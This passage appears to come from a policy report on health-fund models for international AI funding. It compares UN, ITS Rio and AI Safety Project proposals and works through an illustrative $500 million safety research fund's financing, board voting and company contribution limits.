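Several published proposals use health funds as a model for AI, but they mostly aim to spread access to AI rather than make it safer. The largest is a Global Fund for AI, which a UN advisory body recommended in 2024. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out a design for it in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, an undated draft from the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio, has a similar aim. The 2023 study of international institutions discusses two more proposals.

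| Proposal | Model | Starting money | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | The Global Fund, Gavi's vaccine bonds | $1–3 billion | Skills, computing, data and models in the least equipped countries |
| Alliance for Compute Power | Gavi | No figure | Computing and training through regional hubs |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, the Global Fund | No figure | Access to advanced AI |
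| AI Safety Project | CERN, ITER | No figure | Safety research |

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* uses CERN, the European physics laboratory, and ITER, an international fusion project, as its main models for safety research. CEPI, the closest health equivalent of a safety research fund, is not among them. The paper's proposed AI Safety Project would have its own engineers, large computing resources and agreements for access to companies' models. Chatham House, a British policy institute, also describes growing interest in an international research coalition of this kind.

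A central laboratory makes more sense than grants if the main shortage is computing power or secure access to models, because many researchers can share one secure facility. Its main disadvantage is that it could draw safety researchers away from AI companies, where they can best understand the newest systems. The study suggests joint appointments as a partial answer, but leaves open whether a laboratory would be the most effective option. Grants are better suited to theory and test design, since dozens of small teams can try different ideas.

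The UN's Global Fund for AI would concentrate on countries with almost no AI capacity and help them over two to four years. It would work as follows:

- **Money.** Governments and foundations provide the core. Technology companies could add a voluntary 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions.
- **Control.** A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and others, including recipients, guides decisions. Independent panels assess the investments.
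- **Companies.** An advisory group gives smaller donors and civil society a say, without "undue preponderance of commercial interests".
- **Payment.** Some grants depend on results, as at the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria.
- **End.** The fund has an exit strategy and closes when it has met its goals.

At 0.05%, the transaction contribution would raise $100 million from $200 billion of transactions. The UN compares it to the airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. But countries such as France levy that charge as a tax, whereas a technology company could stop donating at any time.

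In February 2026 Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026), which he called "less than one per cent" of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN India). It is unclear whether any government has pledged money. A separate part of the plan, a network of training centres, started in July with members from 19 countries and organisations, according to Fudan University (2026), which helped to organise it. Guterres is stepping down after a decade in office (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026), so the fund is about to lose its main advocate.

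The proposed fund has also moved away from safety. According to ITS Rio, the 2024 version would have paid for benchmarks and testing tools for safe AI models. The Secretary-General's list of essentials is skills, computing, data, models, a national strategy and international collaboration. It includes training for regulators, but testing is no longer a main purpose.

ITS Rio would copy more of Gavi's financing arrangements. Governments, foundations and companies would make multi-year pledges, and recipient countries would pay a growing share as their economies grew. The alliance could also sell "compute bonds" backed by donors' long-term pledges, as IFFIm does for vaccines. The bonds are the least convincing part because AI chips become outdated quickly, whereas a vaccine benefits a child for years. Donors could still be repaying investors for equipment that nobody wants to use.

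There are broader objections to these plans. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* doubts that access is the main obstacle in poorer countries, which may lack the education and infrastructure to benefit from it. Spreading powerful general-purpose systems could also spread dangerous ones. The UN report itself warns about duplication and competition between funds, and notes that several recent announcements did not say where the money would come from. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes routing new AI development funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional banks, with the Global Environment Facility as one model. That facility prefers projects with large outside loans, which is a reason to be careful about copying it.

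Another criticism concerns fairness. Blomquist and colleagues describe fears that safety requirements will slow poorer countries' development, as some governments feared climate rules would. They also cite a critique, prompted by the COVID-19 vaccine shortage, that the language of public goods reduces the state's role to repairing markets and distracts from unequal access. Developing countries are already demanding a greater role in AI rules, as Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports. A fund controlled only by rich donors would have trouble persuading these countries to adopt its tests.

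### An illustrative $500 million fund

The following design uses invented numbers to show how the parts of a safety fund would interact. The fund would raise $500 million for its first five years and another $500 million for the next five.

| Funder | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | $200 million (40%) | $100 million (20%) |
| Largest government | $100 million (20%) | $125 million (25%) |
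| Other governments | $125 million (25%) | $225 million (45%) |
| AI companies | $75 million (15%) | $50 million (10%) |

In the first period, $300 million goes to research on methods and tests, $100 million to regional testing centres and national incident teams, and $40 million to running costs, with $60 million held in reserve. Research spending of $60 million a year would pay for about 100 projects at the Alignment Project's average grant. The Alignment Project shortlisted that many from its only call for proposals, so finding enough good proposals every year would be hard but not unrealistic.

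The foundations' share falls as it did at CEPI, but the drop in their dollar contribution does not follow CEPI's pattern. Here governments must raise their total from $225 million to $350 million, an increase of 56%. If they raise it by only 20%, to $270 million, the second period's total will be $420 million.

The foundations could promise to fill any gap, but governments would then have less reason to pay. The foundations could instead announce the $100 million figure at the start and keep to it, even if the fund shrinks. The second approach is better, provided they announce the figure early enough for finance ministries to plan.

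The board has 11 members. Funding governments elect four, foundations elect two, and governments that receive help but don't contribute elect two. The other three are independent scientists. Ordinary decisions take six votes, so neither the funding governments nor the foundations can control the fund alone, though together they can. Changing the publication policy takes eight votes, however many members attend, so the funders would need at least two votes from members who represent no funder. CEPI's board replaced its access policy at a meeting of seven voting members, which would be too few under this rule.

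Companies can contribute at most $75 million in total and $25 million each. They get no vote and can't choose topics or projects. They pay in advance, so they can't threaten to withhold money over an embarrassing result. A foundation with most of its wealth in one AI company's shares counts as a company. If a developer believes a paper would help attackers, an independent reviewer has 60 days to decide what to remove.

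Companies might not accept these terms. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project was worth about $7.5 million, and this design needs three companies to each give more than three times that amount. If they refuse, the fund loses up to 15% of its money, which is a tolerable loss for keeping it independent.

If the largest government leaves after two years, it will have paid $40 million of its $100 million commitment. The $60 million reserve covers the rest, so the fund can still honour every grant it has signed. Holding this reserve leaves 12% of the fund's money unused at first. If the government stays, the fund can release $20 million of the reserve after each later payment, because the possible loss is smaller.

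The limit on company money could make the loss worse. If the rule were 15% of the total instead of a fixed sum, the most that companies could give would be:

company limit = all other money × 0.15 / 0.85

If everyone else contributes $425 million, the limit on company contributions is $75 million. If everyone else's contributions fall to $365 million, the limit falls to about $64 million, so the fund loses about $11 million more when it is already short of money. The American one-third rule creates the same problem for the Pandemic Fund. Fixing the company limit in dollars avoids this but lets the companies' share rise to 17%.

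A government's promise to pay only if others do is useful before the fund launches, because it reassures each government that it won't be paying alone. If the condition still applies after the launch, one government's departure could lead several more to leave. The conditions should therefore end when the fund opens.

The second period would be much harder to fund. Without the largest government's $125 million, the other governments would have to give $350 million, 2.8 times what they gave before. If foundations kept paying $200 million instead of halving their contribution, the total would reach $475 million, but the planned handover would have failed. A fund of about $375 million is more likely.

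If the departing country is home to the leading AI companies, it could also stop them from sharing models with the fund's researchers. That might be a greater loss than the money, and a financial reserve would not make up for it. The researchers could still study downloadable models and publish tests for others to run, but those models would be some months behind the systems they most need to understand.
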